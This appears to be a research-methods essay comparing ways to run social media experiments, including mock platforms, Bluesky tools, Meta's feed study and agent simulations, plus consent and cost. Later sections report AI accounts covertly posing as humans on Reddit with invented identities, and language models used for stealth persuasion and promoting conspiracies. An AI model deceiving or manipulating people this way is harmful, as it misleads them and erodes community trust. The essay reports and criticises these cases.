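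The developers tested whether altered pages looked genuine. They showed 219 people two posts from the r/funny community, either as they appeared on Reddit or with replaced content, and warned some participants that the posts might have been altered. Ratings of the layout, buttons and content did not differ significantly between real and altered posts, even among people who had been warned.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The developers counted the ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, a generous limit that they chose after collecting the data. One of the two genuine posts was also a poor comparison, because its owner had deleted the title and text. This may have made real posts look odd, and so made it easier for the altered ones to seem equally genuine. The extension also works only on the old desktop version of Reddit.

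*Outer Limits* proposes the most direct test of what a mock platform leaves out: run the same experiment on Reddit's own pages and on a reconstructed copy. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups, on the real page or the copy, with or without warning labels. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects:

(labels − no labels on Reddit's page) − (labels − no labels on the copy)

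Suppose 20% of participants in such a study upvote an unlabelled false post in both settings, and labels reduce this by 8 percentage points on the copy but by 4 on Reddit's page. The study would need about 2,700 people per group, or almost 11,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, participants in both settings would be paid and take part in short sessions, so the comparison would measure the effect of the interface and the community but not of the other differences in the table.

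### Experiments on Bluesky

Bluesky separates the network from the software people use to read it, so outsiders can add their own feeds and moderation tools. The moderation tools include *labellers*, services that attach labels to posts or accounts. Outsiders can also publish a modified client, the app people use to read and post. People can use all of these with their existing accounts and followers.

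William Brady and colleagues tested custom feeds during the 2024 US election in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). According to a summary of the paper, they randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks: one that favoured engagement, a chronological one, and a redesigned one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement feed amplified toxic and moralised political posts, and that the redesigned feed reduced this without making people's overall experience worse.

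An algorithm that demotes extreme users will almost inevitably show fewer extreme posts. The finding about users' experience is more informative because people could have found the calmer feed dull.

Participants' behaviour isn't entirely natural even on a live network. The instructions told people that the study "requires you to use Bluesky in certain ways for 8 weeks", and then told them to use it as they normally would.

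Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe an experiment on warning labels in which a labeller marks false posts and a modified Bluesky client shows the labels only to the treatment group. The client can also record how long each post stays on screen and which replies people abandon. Bluesky's public data stream would show how participants' followers respond, so researchers could look for effects on people outside the sample, which is hard to do with a browser extension on X.

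Their design also shows how ethical safeguards can make a live platform more artificial. To avoid spreading falsehoods, the client only simulates reposts of posts marked as misinformation, and it hides participants' new posts from people outside the study. The interface and incoming posts are still real, but nobody outside the study can reply to what participants write. If the researchers recruit paid volunteers who have never used Bluesky, as in this example, the problems of unfamiliar people and an unfamiliar platform return.

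### Meta's chronological feed and the dispute over it

Full cooperation from a company removes most of these limits, but the result may still apply only to the period studied. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Meta around the 2020 US election. The researchers moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months.

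People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Yet their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the usual algorithm changed during the experiment. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, which they say were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group's algorithm was therefore more restrictive than usual for part of the experiment. In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

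The original study reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes might matter. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so about 56% of it fell on or after election day. Set the chronological feed's share at 100, which puts the algorithm's average at 59.1. If the changes lowered the algorithm's share by 24% during that 56% of the time, its usual level would have been

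59.1 / (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.76) ≈ 68

The gap would then be about 32% rather than 41%. This calculation assumes that the changes caused the whole drop and did not affect the chronological feed, and it combines two definitions of untrustworthy content. On these assumptions, the chronological feed still shows more untrustworthy content than Facebook's ordinary algorithm, but the study's estimate of the difference is too large.

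Guess and colleagues replied in a letter that *Science* published with the critique. Their original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But readers could not judge how unusual the control feed was without knowing about Facebook's changes. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

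The dispute is more about what content people saw than about the finding that their attitudes did not detectably change. Two other studies suggest reasons not to generalise from that null result.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an independent experiment in 2023, paying 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people already using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues plausibly suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in the chronological feed afterwards.

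The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker for some questions than for others. Switching the algorithm on made people 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and switching it off made them 1 point less likely. A test of whether these two effects are equal and opposite gives a p-value of about 0.10, calculated from the published figures. Only 24% of the sample had been using the chronological feed, and those people may react differently from users who never left the default. Affective polarisation did not change when the algorithm was switched on or off, and it did not change on Facebook either.

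*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that users felt worse about the other party straight after reading posts chosen by an engagement algorithm. The Meta study instead measured general attitudes weeks or months into the experiment, and it did not address whether an algorithm changes what people write.

Facebook has also changed since 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) links Meta's decisions to show less news with several sharp falls in reactions to news outlets. In one case, average reactions fell by about a third. After Meta reversed those decisions, they rose by 88%. An experiment that compared a chronological feed with Facebook's algorithm in 2023 would therefore have had a different control condition from the one in 2020.

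### Comparing Meta's results with a simulation

It might seem natural to use the Meta experiment to check the simulated chronological feed that reduced inequality among agents. But the two studies share almost no outcomes:

| Outcome | Meta's experiment | Simulated chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | Fell substantially | The software sets the number of turns |
| Political and untrustworthy content seen | Increased | Depends on the posts that researchers and the model supply |
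| Polarisation and political knowledge | No significant change | Not measured |
| Inequality in followers | Not a reported outcome | Fell by a large amount |
| Separation of the parties in who follows whom | Not a reported outcome | No reduction |

The treatments differ as well. Meta's participants had a fully chronological feed, while the simulation reordered only the half of each timeline that came from strangers. Meta changed the feed for only a sample of users, so even with perfect data, its experiment could not show how follower counts would develop if the whole platform switched. The simulation switched every agent, so it tested the effect of a platform-wide change, though only on agents.

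A useful check needs an outcome that can be measured in both the simulation and the live experiment. Researchers could switch the feed for a small share of agents, leave the rest with the ordinary algorithm, and record how much of what the treated agents see comes from politically mixed sources. They could then compare the change with the one measured on Facebook. A match would support the simulation's account of exposure to content but not its claim about inequality.

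### One question, nine methods

Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate seven approaches as low, medium or high on nine properties: ecological validity, control, observability, ethical and legal compliance, independence from the platform, scale, ease of use, isolation and reproducibility. They rate ecological validity as high only for experiments on live platforms that don't rely on an added layer such as a browser extension. They rate open platforms such as Bluesky as medium for control and independence, and low for ease of use.

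These scores are the authors' judgement, which they discussed and revised over about four months until they agreed. They intend the scores to describe broad tendencies. The paper also reports correlations between the properties, such as a perfect one between independence and reproducibility. These correlations come from only six approaches, all rated by the same people, so they describe the authors' view of the field and are not separate evidence of a trade-off.

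A single score for such a broad notion of ecological validity can also hide important differences. A Bluesky experiment with paid newcomers has a realistic setting and an unrealistic sample. For a particular study, it is more useful to ask what each method would estimate. For warning labels and sharing, the answers are:

| Method | What it would estimate |
|---|---|
| Survey that shows single posts | The effect of labels on what people say they would share |
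| Mock platform with one participant | The effect on pressing "share" when the post reaches nobody |
| Mock platform with groups of real people | The effect of labelling a whole small community, usually of strangers, including how members influence each other |
| All-agent simulation | The effect on the sharing decisions of a particular language model |
| Researchers' own accounts on a live platform | The effect of a warning written into a post on reactions from whoever the platform shows it to |
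| Browser extension | The effect on real sharing by desktop users who install it, while their friends see no labels |
| Outer Limits | The effect on votes and comments that participants believe are public; measuring shares would need extra code |
| Bluesky labeller and client | The effect on reposting by people who opt in, or on attempts to repost if the client blocks false posts |
| Experiment run by the company | The effect of official labels on ordinary users, at a time and under an algorithm that the company chooses |

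Two of these methods can give different answers and both be right. Suppose labels cut sharing by 8 points on a mock platform and by 3 points with a browser extension. The mock platform may have exaggerated the effect, or it may have shown only strangers' posts, while people on the live platform also see posts from friends and share those despite a label. Researchers could use the extension's data to estimate the effect separately for friends' and strangers' posts. If the effect is close to 8 points for strangers' posts, the mock platform was probably accurate for posts of that kind.

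## Protecting participants and making the study repeatable

Participants on Spark Social agreed to join a study, but they probably didn't expect an AI system to run all six other accounts. According to the consent form, bots write "some of the content". But GPT-4 or the researchers wrote everything in the feed except the participant's own posts and comments, so the wording was true but misleading.

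### Consent and deception

A more accurate consent form would state that AI may run some or all of the other accounts, or that researchers may have written their posts in advance. Participants still wouldn't know which accounts were artificial. If a study needs a cover story, researchers can ask people to agree beforehand to learn the study's full purpose only at the end.

Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist quoted in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), argues that participants provide a service and must therefore know about the risks, even low ones. In Spark Social's form, Neubrander and colleagues warned participants that they might dislike others' opinions, and told them they could block any account or withdraw at any time. But the researchers promised the full $7.50 only to people who finished, which gives upset participants a reason to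 stay. Paying the full amount to anyone who leaves in distress would make it easier to withdraw.

Disclosure can also change the result. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. An experiment that discloses its AI-run accounts could therefore overstate how well the same accounts would persuade people who thought they were human.

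This is a good reason for deception when the research question involves participants' beliefs about the other users. It is a weaker reason in a study of buttons or feed order, unless a pilot that randomises disclosure shows that disclosure changes people's behaviour a lot.

### Abuse, false claims and harm between participants

In an experiment on incivility, the insults are the treatment, so researchers can't remove them. They can limit how severe the insults are, exclude threats and slurs, and warn people in the consent form. This is easier with a script, because an ethics committee can read every post in advance, than on a platform like Spark Social, where GPT-4 wrote most of the feed during the sessions. VIRENA can apply its moderation rules to AI-run accounts as well as to people. A rule meant to protect participants should delete messages immediately, or participants may read them first.

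False claims can do harm even when they are made politely. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people it argued into the theory reported more trust in AI than people it argued out of it. Instructing the model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. AI-run accounts should have that instruction unless the experiment is testing the effects of false claims.

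When real participants share a platform, they can hurt each other, for example by making threats or taking a screenshot of a confession. Hoes and colleagues expect closed platforms to simplify ethical review because nothing touches participants' real accounts, but a closed platform doesn't prevent these harms. The consent form should make clear that researchers can't promise other participants will keep what they read confidential. Researchers should also follow up with the target of any abuse, because banning the abuser doesn't help someone who is already upset.

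### When to stop

Researchers should intervene immediately if anyone makes a credible threat or mentions self-harm. Before seeing any results, they should also set a rule for pausing the whole study. Suppose they pause if at least 3 of the first 50 participants report serious distress. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of an unnecessary pause is only 1.4%. If the true rate is 10%, they have an 89% chance of catching the problem. Waiting for a statistically significant difference between conditions could expose many more people to harm.

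VIRENA lets researchers stop one condition or all of them, and records which participants they stopped. If they stop only the hostile condition, they should compare its participants with people who took part in the other conditions over the same period. Otherwise, a change in recruitment or in the news could look like an effect of the treatment.

### Debriefing and stored posts

A debriefing should tell participants which accounts were artificial, correct each false claim and explain why the researchers withheld information. It should also let participants withdraw their data. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy beliefs, but a brief note that "some posts were inaccurate" may not work as well as a specific correction.

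People who quit early never reach a debriefing on the last screen, and they may be the ones who were most upset. Researchers can use the recruitment panel to send the debriefing to everyone who started. Researchers may want to wait until data collection ends so that early participants can't reveal the deception to later ones. The wait would have been about a day for the curiosity experiment, but Neubrander and colleagues don't describe any debriefing.

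Stored posts can identify people even without their names. Reagle (2023), in *Reddit Research Ethics*, tried to find the original posts behind 22 research reports on Reddit. He traced the sources for all 3 reports that quoted posts word for word, and for 11 of the 19 that reworded them. Search engines can't find posts on a closed platform, but participants may still reveal who they are by mentioning their employer or reusing a phrase from a public account.

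Neubrander and colleagues kept Prolific identifiers off the platform, linked records only when necessary and withheld everything participants wrote. This protects participants but prevents other teams from checking the curiosity scores against the posts. A compromise is to publish the scores and let approved researchers read the text on a secure server. Publishing only the AI-written replies could still expose participants, because a reply may repeat what a participant revealed.

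The language model's provider may also receive participants' posts. Hoes and colleagues host VIRENA's data in Switzerland, but researchers connect its AI-run accounts to a model provider of their choice. The consent form should name any outside company that will process what people write.

### What social media users think

For *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 499 Americans who regularly used Facebook, X or Reddit. Of these, 84.8% were at least slightly aware that academics sometimes use social media data. When asked which methods academics had used in experiments, 66.3% selected fake accounts, 51.8% private messages and 42.9% public posts on users' profiles. Some were probably guessing, so these figures may overstate what people knew.

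Respondents generally found four published field experiments somewhat acceptable, though liberals rated them 0.37 points higher than conservatives on a scale from −2 to 2. The survey also asked what determined their level of concern about such research:

| Feature of the study | Respondents who called it extremely important |
|---|---|
| Whether participants are aware of the study | 38.3% |
| Type of data | 21.2% |
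| Number of users studied | 16.1% |
| Length of data collection | 11.2% |

Respondents cared less about whether a person or an automated account delivered the treatment. This suggests that secrecy worries people more than automation does, but the survey predates the Zurich experiment described below, and opinions may have changed since. Straub and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, whose members have chosen to take part in research and may be more tolerant of it than most users.

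The questions were about live platforms. People on an independent platform know they are in a study, which partly addresses the main concern. But they may not know what the study is about, so debriefing still matters. Straub and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention any debriefing.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, but 21 soon had their posts hidden from the community. The remaining 13 posted about 1,700 comments.

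| | Spark Social | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Everyone agreed to join a study | Nobody did |
| Information about AI | Incomplete, in the consent form | None until after the experiment |
| Invented identities | A fitness coach, a tax accountant and four others | Included a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter |
| Personal information | Participants supplied basic demographics | An AI system inferred traits from users' posting histories |
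| People who could see the posts | One participant in each feed | Anyone reading the thread |

The inferred traits included age, race, gender, location and political beliefs, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers told the model in its instructions that users had given informed consent.

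The researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harm and that the experiment needed people who were unaware of it. They argued that studies with consent can't show how users behave when they don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them. Independent platforms do have this limitation, because their participants know that researchers may be watching. But it doesn't explain why the researchers never asked the moderators for permission. The moderators said they would have refused, though they had helped other researchers.

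Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Afterwards, the university formally warned the principal investigator but judged the risks minimal, according to a response quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, disagreed and called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish the results.

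The university seems to have considered mainly the risk to individuals, such as trauma. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab said the community could also be harmed, because its members may no longer trust that they are talking to people. A contained platform avoids this risk to an existing community, though former participants may become suspicious of later studies.

Researchers can study covert persuasion without entering an online community. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions: a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared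 with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The experiment weakens the claim that covert persuasion has to be studied in an unsuspecting community, though it doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot posed as a human stranger on Reddit.

### What another team needs

A written description is rarely enough to rebuild a feed. Neubrander and colleagues mention three prefilled comments in their main text and eight in an appendix summary, but the feed printed in the same appendix contains ten. The file that the app loaded would settle which number is right. To repeat a study, another team needs:

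- the platform's code, the versions of the software it depends on, and screenshots of the interface in every condition
- all prewritten posts, with their images, times and starting numbers of likes
- the recruitment message, consent form, instructions and survey questions
- the complete prompts, including text that the platform adds automatically
- the exact model version, its settings and the dates of use
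- the random seeds for assigning participants and for choices within the software
- logs of every request to the model, every reply, and every error or retry
- a record of what each participant saw and when

VIRENA exports much of the last item, and researchers can copy a whole condition, including its posts, AI-run accounts and moderation rules. Hoes and colleagues write that this fully specifies the condition, but it doesn't if the accounts depend on a commercial model that the provider later changes.

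### When the model changes or disappears

A commercial provider can update a model under the same name or withdraw it, and researchers can't run the old version because they never had a copy. Neubrander and colleagues identify their model only as "gpt-4-turbo-preview", without a dated version. They point out that everyone took part within 24 hours, which limits the risk that the model changed between participants. The short window protects the comparison between groups but doesn't help a team that wants to repeat the experiment years later.

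Open-weight models reduce this problem because researchers can download and keep the numerical values that determine the model's behaviour. They also need to save the software that runs the model, because small differences in calculation can occasionally change a word. If each of 10,000 calls has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a different word, the run has about a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of repeating exactly. Exact repetition is useful for finding software faults, but for most causal questions it is enough that the average effect stays the same across new runs.

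If researchers save a model's outputs, others can check the analysis after the model is no longer available, or replay the old feed to new participants. When a provider announces that it will retire a model, researchers can run the old and new versions side by side and measure how much the effect changes.

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* proposes a standard way to describe all-agent simulations. EASE separates the environment, the agents, the simulation engine (which controls who acts and when) and the evaluation. Its open-source software, SiliSocS, saves the settings, seeds, starting scenario and logs of each run, and links them to the hypothesis being tested.

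The EASE team used it to rebuild an earlier echo-chamber simulation. In one type of network, polarisation rose by 0.590, close to the original 0.584, but the increase in similarity between neighbours' opinions was 14% smaller than in the original and the fall in disagreement was 23% smaller. Results for two other network types differed more. When the team later replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small open-weight model, neighbours no longer tended to agree. An open-weight model makes future runs easier to repeat, but it may not reproduce a result from a commercial one. The team also acknowledges that a complete configuration file can preserve flaws in a study's design.

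### What the studies cost

Neubrander and colleagues report $25,917.34 in participant compensation, including the pilot, but their appendix shows that this total also includes Prolific's fees. Based on the number of payments and bonuses, participants received about $19,438 and Prolific about $6,479. The total is $10.32 per approved submission and excludes the costs of the language model, app development and staff. If each AI-written post or comment cost two cents, the model would have added about $2,500.

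The table uses the same $10.32 for other platforms with human participants. The all-agent figure is based on an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour for the largest OASIS simulation, which took up to a week on 24 processors.

| Kind of platform | Approximate cost | What the figure omits |
|---|---|---|
| One participant among scripted accounts | $10,300 for 1,000 people | Writing the posts, servers, staff |
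| One participant among AI-run accounts | $25,900 for 2,512 submissions | Language model, app development, staff |
| Real participants in groups of 20 | $12,400 for 1,200 people | Pay for waiting, replacements, moderators |
| Agents only | $8,000 for one run with a million agents | Repeat runs, failed runs, staff, tests on people |

Groups are more expensive than they look. With a design effect of 1.95, the cost per independent participant is about $20 instead of $10.

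Small all-agent studies can be very cheap. Larooij and Törnberg's test of six platform changes involved 35 runs of 10,000 turns each, which would have cost about $210 if each turn used 3,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) at 20 cents per million. Checking such a result on people costs far more. Distinguishing an 8-point drop in sharing from a 5-point one takes about 5,600 participants, or roughly $58,000 at the curiosity study's rate.
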